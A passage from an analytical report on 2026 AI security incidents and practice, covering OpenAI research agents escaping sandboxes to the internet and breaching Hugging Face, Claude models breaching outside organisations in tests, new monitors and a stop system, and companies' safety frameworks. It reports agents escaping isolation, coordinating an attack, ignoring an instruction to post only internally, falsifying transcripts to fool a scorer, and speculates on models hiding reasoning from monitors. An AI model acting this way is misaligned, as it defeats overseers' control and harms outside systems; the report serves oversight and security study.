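On 6 July OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online with the known routes blocked, but agents reached the internet through it again within two days. On 20 July OpenAI blocked research agents from using the service, and it later removed the service from their environment. Unlike the earlier patch, this redesign prevented agents from escaping through any flaw in the service, known or unknown.

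OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the new monitoring. Simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review what the model did, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The design resembles Anthropic's two-stage filters.

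OpenAI set stricter rules for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. After concluding in August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing.

### Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's September incident

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic apparently had no check that caught the misconfiguration before the models acted on it. A developer might catch such an error by having a harmless program try to reach systems outside the test environment before each test.

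In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The three breaches make this hard to accept without more evidence, though they may reflect weaknesses in the test environments more than in the guardrails on Anthropic's products. Anthropic later began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet, two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar policy in October, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

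OpenAI's next escape happened on 20 September, during training rather than a cyber test. By then the company had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. It had built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where models can practise browsing. A model exploited a network misconfiguration and reached an outside chatbot.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. In July, OpenAI didn't discover what the agents had done until 12 days after they returned to the internet.

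By September OpenAI had both isolation and monitoring, but one misconfiguration could still open a gap in the isolation. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and used the time to attack its own sandboxes.

### Setting the strongest models against the sandbox

OpenAI used teams of agents, built on its models with the strongest cyber abilities, to look for weaknesses in its research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, groups the weaknesses they found into escapes from virtual machines, routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should be isolated. A virtual machine is software that imitates a separate computer, so a program that escapes from one can reach the real computer underneath.

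After July, OpenAI kept a few connections to outside services for purposes such as logging and checking users' identities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the red team found flaws in almost all of these services, and each flaw gave the agents a limited form of internet access. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and reported the flaws to the vendors. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI also fixed flaws in several virtual machines and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

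This is some of the best available evidence for continuous red teaming. OpenAI had strong reason to get the work right after its recent public embarrassment. It had brought in outside security experts and redesigned its network, yet another round of attacks still found serious flaws.

OpenAI also said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes that the monitors would notice only after the agent was out. OpenAI gave no figures on how much effort an escape took before and after the repairs, which would be the most useful measure of progress.

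Like OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas, these agents may share blind spots with their targets. The exercise is also risky because a red-team agent that succeeds is a capable attacker that has just escaped. Developers therefore need monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agents before this kind of red teaming begins.

OpenAI announced such a system, called Control Room, in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identity number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. Once someone orders a stop, the model's output for that job ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

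These are two of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because thousands of research jobs have their own changing code, and it could not rely on each job to stop itself. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Under that rule, if the monitors had detected the earlier internet access, the test would have stopped automatically, and the 27 June decision to let it continue would not have been left to the on-call team.

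### Making the case before training continues

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case, covering the technical safeguards, how staff operate them and the investigation of past incidents. By November, according to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. The evidence includes the results of red teaming the sandbox.

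A safety case for the July tests would have had to explain why agents couldn't reach the internet through the shared service. Agents had done so on 26 May, so an accurate safety case would have had to describe how the problem was fixed. But its author would have needed to know about the May incident, and OpenAI reported that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

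OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its own staff approve the safety cases, though it has begun to give outside assessors access to some of this work.

By the time of its November post, OpenAI had decided to rely mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. Once employees and customers need the model to do useful work with real systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment.

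### What did the changes cost?

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The September pause lasted another 11 days. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

On average, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies a good deal between jobs. The figure applies only to the output being monitored, not to OpenAI's total computing.

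OpenAI describes the cost of the engineering as great but has not given a figure. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said in September that the company couldn't simply disconnect its models, because training needs many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet was worth the burden for a company acting alone. He thought it would practically require moving research teams into the data centres.

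OpenAI's arrangement is cheaper than the one Adler described, but it relies on a stored copy of the web, which cannot respond exactly as live websites do. If models learn to tell the two apart, their good behaviour in training may be a poor guide to their behaviour outside it. OpenAI plans to keep this training offline until its safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said what improvements that would take.

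Such choices can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Another InfoCom report, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), notes OpenAI's complaint that it has to make them without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks but said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident, so the delay can't be counted as an effect of the escapes.

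OpenAI would have had to pay for monitoring and isolation whenever it introduced them, so these costs don't show that adding security late is more expensive than adding it early. The pauses are a better example of the drawbacks of delay, since a company that had built the same controls before training its models would not have had to stop and wait for them.

### Would the new monitors have caught the July escape?

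OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July through it. According to Business Today, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would have had plenty of time to stop the attack if they had acted on the alert.

The timing suggests that OpenAI counted from an escape on the night of 9 July. Its list of events shows that agents had already reached a public website early on 8 July, about three days before the breach. The alert would still have been early enough, but may not have come within 30 minutes of the agents' first contact with the internet.

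The replay shows that the new system can detect the attack that prompted OpenAI to build it. This is a useful check, since a failure would mean the system needed more work. But like rerunning old attacks on a new version of Gemini, it gives little idea of how the system would handle new attacks. OpenAI developed the monitors after studying the July records at length, so the monitors are more likely to catch this attack than an unfamiliar one.

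A replay also can't show how many false alarms the monitors raise on ordinary days. If they watched 50,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would receive 50 false alarms daily and might well dismiss a real alert. On 27 June a tool raised an alert and people investigated it, but the test continued.

The recorded agents can't react to the new monitors either. A future model that expects monitoring might write down less of its reasoning, or act more slowly to avoid attention. METR found that the July agents had researched ways to alter their own records to fool the scorer, and had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors received.

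The September incident is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors caught an escape that nobody had shown them in advance. But it was only one brief escape by one model. OpenAI could learn more by having a separate red team stage new escapes at unannounced times, then measuring how often and how quickly staff stop them.

### Four explanations of what went wrong

The first explanation is that security came too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out, and OpenAI agrees that some of them could have led to an earlier response. California goes further in its lawsuit, counting the breach among 80 incidents that show a loss of control and blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of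 the accounts of the case cited here reports that a court has tested those claims.

In its defence, OpenAI says that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that its controls reflected the threat as the company understood it at the time. This is reasonable for the original design, since few people would have planned for hundreds of agents cooperating through a package service. It is much less convincing for the period after 26 May, when staff had seen agents do something similar. Recognising the shared login as a weakness also required no foresight about AI, because separating users is a basic rule of computer security.

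Others see the escapes mainly as a failure of alignment. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents may not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR later found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of forbidden systems had both become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. Training had reinforced some of this behaviour by rewarding it.

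The problem appeared in more than one test. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of a model that was told to post its results only to an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results publicly as well. Less persistent models had given up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests missed before employees began using a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before letting a limited group use the model again.

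Better alignment would help a lot, but containment would probably still be necessary. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's usual product instructions and software made its models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If the number of agents that joined the attack had fallen by the same factor, about seven would have joined instead of 700. Seven agents would have had far less help from each other, but a single agent started the message board.

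The third explanation, basic misconfiguration, fits Anthropic's breaches and the September escape well, and also fits part of the July incident. Willison quotes the technology chief of Modal, a cloud computing company, as saying that the agent had used a service that one of Modal's customers left open to anyone on the internet. But careful configuration would not have removed the unknown flaws in July. OpenAI also argues that agents search so quickly and thoroughly that they may find any mistake a company makes. If so, misconfiguration is also a design problem, because systems need to stay secure even when a company makes one mistake.

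Finally, some may conclude that developers shouldn't run tests that remove a model's safeguards and reward it for breaking into systems. Such tests have obvious dangers, and organisations other than OpenAI have encountered them too. In August, AISI told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test, all in controlled networks built to imitate real ones. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another company's models.

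OpenAI wants to keep the tests, because a developer that doesn't know what a model can do can't choose suitable safeguards for it. Banning them would also have left much of the danger, because the agent that first tried to get out in May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the September escape happened in training. Developers could reduce the risk without banning the tests by removing tasks that no model has solved, or by giving agents a way to report that a task seems impossible. But removing every unsolved task would make the tests less useful for measuring stronger models, since some of those tasks may be very hard rather than impossible.

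The late arrival of security measures best explains how far the July agents got. So many tried because of how OpenAI had trained and tested them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. For now, OpenAI keeps its frontier models offline during training because it can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

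## Who asks developers for these practices, and do developers follow them?

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies all ask for early security design and adversarial testing, but most of what they have written is advice. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. Neither the Act nor the main guidelines clearly require continuous red teaming, in which testers look for new attacks in every round. Leading developers do a good deal of testing anyway, but they largely decide for themselves when to repeat it, and outsiders can check only part of what they report.

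### Advice, standards and law

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023 with 21 other agencies from countries including Japan, Nigeria and Chile. The guidelines cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. CISA calls them recommendations and says they apply to all AI systems, not just the most advanced.

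In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code, and later a European standard, EN 304 223. Many of the provisions use the word "shall", but they bind only organisations that choose to adopt them. A customer can also make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

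NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds advice on AI to the agency's general guide to writing secure software.

The EU's AI Act has had binding rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code of practice, with a chapter on safety and security, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

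California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Document | Early design | Repeated adversarial testing | Status |
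|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | Security is a core requirement from the design stage on | Red-team before release, and treat major updates like new versions | Advice |
| UK code and European standard | Design for security as well as performance | Test before release and again after major updates | Voluntary |
| NIST profile | Include AI models in security requirements and risk assessments | Include red teaming, and retest after retraining | Advice |
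| EU AI Act | Reduce systemic risks and protect the model, by whatever design works | Do and document adversarial testing, at no fixed interval | Duty for the most powerful models |
| California's law | Describe the safeguards | Describe the assessments, including any by outsiders | Duty to publish a framework and follow it |

Under most of this advice, developers need to retest a product only when it changes, even if attackers have found a new technique.

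### When do companies promise to test again?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Under most of these policies, the developer first assesses whether a model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, whether its safeguards would stop an attacker. A company can therefore promise to test its models' abilities often but commit to very little repeated red teaming.

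The policies of three leading developers differ most in what triggers a new assessment.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | A separate risk analysis if it is significantly more capable than models already analysed | A full assessment before the first outside release | Automated tests before outside release of every frontier model |
| Updated model | Included in the next regular report, or sooner if much more capable | A full assessment if new abilities could undermine the earlier safety argument | New tests if it might cross a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover |
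| Fixed interval | A report every three to six months | None for models | A decision every six months on whether to update reports on the most capable models |
| Outside review | Required in limited cases | Where the company considers it appropriate | Where the company thinks the release warrants it |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the only one of the three policies with a regular public report on all released models. Each report must describe the safeguards in place and any notable departures from what the previous report described, so the company has to re-examine models that haven't changed. However, the policy doesn't require new attacks for each report. For models that could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic also plans to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks through red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, which is the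 closest any of the three policies comes to continuous red teaming.

Anthropic has a harder goal for models that could automate its own research. By the time such models exist, it wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This is a good goal because Anthropic could measure it, for instance by having both groups attack the same model version for the same number of hours. It would be hard to reach, judging by the contest in which a crowd beat every challenge and the attack software did not.

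Google DeepMind used to plan its tests at set intervals. Its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for a round of tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead calls for another full assessment only when a model has become significantly more capable. The company checks for this after each post-training run, using the model's size, its scores on general tests and sometimes a few automated safety tests. This saves a lot of work on minor updates, but ability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. Some versions of Gemini were easier to attack than their predecessors, and an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users did harm without giving the model any dangerous new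 ability. A developer who checks only for new abilities could miss both problems.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a broader list of triggers. It includes significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. It also includes minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, although OpenAI has to run some kind of test to detect one. The company treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do, and says it will reassess as methods improve.

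OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because they can reuse safeguards from earlier releases. Reusing a permission check that works the same way with every model is sensible, but reusing a filter is riskier because attackers may have spent the months between releases learning to beat it.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the EU. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The six-monthly decision in the table comes from the newer document. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if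 the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. Under the first exception, better attacks on an unchanged model again wouldn't require an update, unless OpenAI decides they undermine its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

The new framework also says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts. The EU code is firmer and expects signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.

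Developers often do more than their policies require. Google DeepMind continuously runs attacks on Gemini, and OpenAI repeatedly has its strongest models try to escape its training environment. This is encouraging, but either company could stop without breaking a specific promise in these frameworks.

### Can companies rewrite their promises?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations unless it is confident that its competitors are doing so too.

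In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy takes significant responsibility for it and says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* holds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that competitors could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the new version contains no hard commitments and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good safety argument.

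The other two companies have similar exceptions. Google DeepMind can consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected, since releasing its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but would allow it to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

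OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is meant for the most dangerous models, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The August 2026 pauses held back Astra work that fell short of a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI formally designated Astra Critical on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest planned training run.

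The pauses suggest that OpenAI took the rule seriously. But it's hard to say whether the company fully complied, because that depends on whether its tougher standard was the one the rule called for. OpenAI wrote the rule, set the standard and judged the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time. Revising a framework after a serious incident is reasonable, but no outsider had to agree that OpenAI had met the old rule before it moved to a new one, which is a weakness.

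California's law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes some promises harder to abandon but also gives companies a reason to publish vague frameworks. thezvi wonders whether Anthropic chose soft commitments to avoid violating the laws in California and New York. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents, and it attributes the change to competition. The incentive to be vague exists whatever Anthropic's motives were, and a law that set a minimum amount of testing would reduce it.

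### Do companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023, including internal and external security testing before release. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

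The researchers used public information, so a zero could mean that a company protects its weights badly or that it says nothing about how it protects them. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. The scores are therefore better evidence about disclosure than about security. They do show that the public could not confirm that most of these companies were keeping an important promise.

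The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. The grades cover much more than testing and depend partly on reviewers' opinions. They also predate the policy changes and escapes of 2026, so they are weak evidence of where these companies stand now.

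OpenAI's own account of how it met its commitments, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), lists a network of outside red teamers, work with METR and Apollo Research, bug bounties for security flaws, and tests of its o1 models by the US and UK government institutes. It doesn't report how many serious flaws these efforts found or how many OpenAI fixed, though the system cards for individual models include some of that information.

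Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to test some of its latest models, down from months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on severe risks, replied that automation had allowed it to strike "a good balance". In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly explains that it was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper investigations to check them.

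Heidecke has a point, since software can now run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks. But automation helps less with attacks that people discover by learning how a particular system behaves. Anthropic's week-long public challenge would have looked like a complete success if it had ended after five days. A short test may be enough for a minor update, but it is weak evidence of how well a new model resists patient attackers.

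Outsiders have trouble confirming even who does the work. OpenAI's 2025 account names a preparedness team as part of its safety governance. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

The best recent change is that OpenAI has begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro describes what each will do:

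- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

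Depending on the task, the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. This is far more access than a tester with an ordinary account has, and it lets outsiders examine safety work during development, which a test just before release doesn't allow. OpenAI links the programme to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so political pressure probably played a part. The first reports aren't out yet, and their value will depend on whether they include findings that embarrass the company.

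### Why is it so hard for outsiders to check?

Suppose an outside researcher discovers that a planted calendar entry makes the email assistant leak private mail. Her experiments look like an attack, so the assistant's developer might close her account or threaten to sue her. The developer's bug bounty may cover ordinary software flaws but not misbehaviour by the model. Several other assistants may use the same model and share the weakness, but she doesn't know whom to tell.

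*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. The third is a way to distribute reports to everyone affected, because many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models.

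Software companies have accepted reports from outsiders in roughly this way for decades, so there is good reason to think it could work for AI. AI flaws are harder to handle, though, because a jailbreak may work only one time in fifty, while a software flaw can usually be reproduced exactly. People may also disagree about whether the AI's answer was harmful. A useful report would therefore have to include the model version, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes.

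A bounty can't fully replace legal protection, because the company chooses which flaws count, how much to pay and often whether the finder may publish. Anthropic's contests produced unusually good data on its filters, but they covered only the questions Anthropic had chosen. A researcher who worries about a different problem needs permission to look for it, even if nobody pays her. The EU code partly addresses this by asking signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to sue those who follow certain rules.

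Outsiders find it even harder to check how a company reaches its decisions. Anthropic sets fairly demanding standards for reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation and the people doing the review can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue or reputation. Reviewers see the reports with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

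However, the policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that could automate Anthropic's research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request a review. A yearly outside check covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Outsiders have even less of a role at Google DeepMind. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes some of the latest changes but calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

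### Is red teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) examined how companies and researchers used the term "red teaming" and found little agreement on its purpose, what to attack, who should do it, or what should happen to the results. They think red teaming is useful, but argue that offering it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much.

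Their criticism suggests checking whether readers can learn from a published account what the attackers could do, how often they succeeded, and what the developer repaired. Reporting a result that makes the developer's product look bad is also a good sign. The table applies this check to four accounts.

| Account | Attackers' access | Success rates | Unflattering result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
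| Google DeepMind's report on Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes, 94.6% after training | Yes |
| Anthropic's papers on its filters | Yes | Yes | Yes, several universal jailbreaks | Yes |
| OpenAI's post on the Atlas browser | Yes | No | Yes, one attack in detail | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 update on its commitments | In general terms | No | No | No specific repair |

The first two accounts are clearly not just for show, because a reader can use them to argue that the defences are still inadequate. The 2025 update is the easiest to criticise, because a company could write the same list whether its testers found two serious flaws or two hundred. But it was a summary for a summit, not a technical report.

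Since 2024 some companies have become more open about the limits of their tests. OpenAI says its fixed tests cover known kinds of misbehaviour, so it also studies real use and has AI agents search for new failures. Its system cards for GPT-6.2 describe tests for several specific problems, such as an agent attacking systems outside its task or hiding an obstacle from the user. These tests answer part of Feffer and colleagues' complaint about vague purposes.

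The charge is still fair when a company announces that it has "extensively red-teamed" a product but gives no details. These companies publish detailed results for only some of their products, and the charge is also hard to dismiss for the rest. A few excellent papers can make a company's testing look more thorough than it is. The Gemini report is evidence only about the versions and attacks it covers, so it doesn't show that Google tests every product as thoroughly.

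Even sincere testing can give only the appearance of safety if nobody has to act on the results. OpenAI, for example, released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users despite some expert testers' doubts. A developer can guard against this by deciding before a test which results would delay the release. If it also publishes that decision, outsiders can check whether the developer followed it without learning how any attack works.

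### What can smaller developers afford?

Few developers can pay for a two-month contest or give four outside organisations access to their training runs, and most don't need to. The 2023 guidelines are mainly for companies that build on models hosted by someone else, including small and medium-sized organisations. A five-person company that makes an email assistant on a hosted model can't retrain the model or inspect its internal activity, but it decides which tools the model gets, which addresses it can write to and when the user must approve a message. These decisions may protect users more than extra training would.

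Limiting the tools costs little if the company does it at the start. Regular attacks are affordable too. Trying 200 saved attacks ten times each on every new version takes 2,000 runs, which would cost $40 at two cents a run. Searching for new attacks takes more staff time, and half a day a week would be about a tenth of one person's job. Free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT can do some of the work.

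A small company has particular reason to repeat its tests, because its supplier may update the model without changing anything the company can see. It can reduce this risk by using a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and testing the next version before switching. It also needs the supplier to tell it about known weaknesses. Otherwise, hundreds of small companies may each pay to discover the same flaw, which is another argument for the shared reports that Longpre and colleagues propose.

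Lawmakers have to decide how much to require of small developers. Anthropic recommends avoiding unnecessary burdens on them, and suggests that one safety analysis could cover a whole category of models. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, while the EU's threshold depends mainly on the computing power used in training. Revenue reasonably indicates who can afford a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger because a small company that publishes the weights of a very capable model can do as much harm as a large one. For severe risks, the EU's approach seems better, although computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

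The maker of the email assistant falls well below both thresholds. If it tests every update and its competitor doesn't, customers probably won't see the difference until one of the products leaks their mail. Large customers could change this by asking for recent test results before they buy and asking what the company fixed afterwards.
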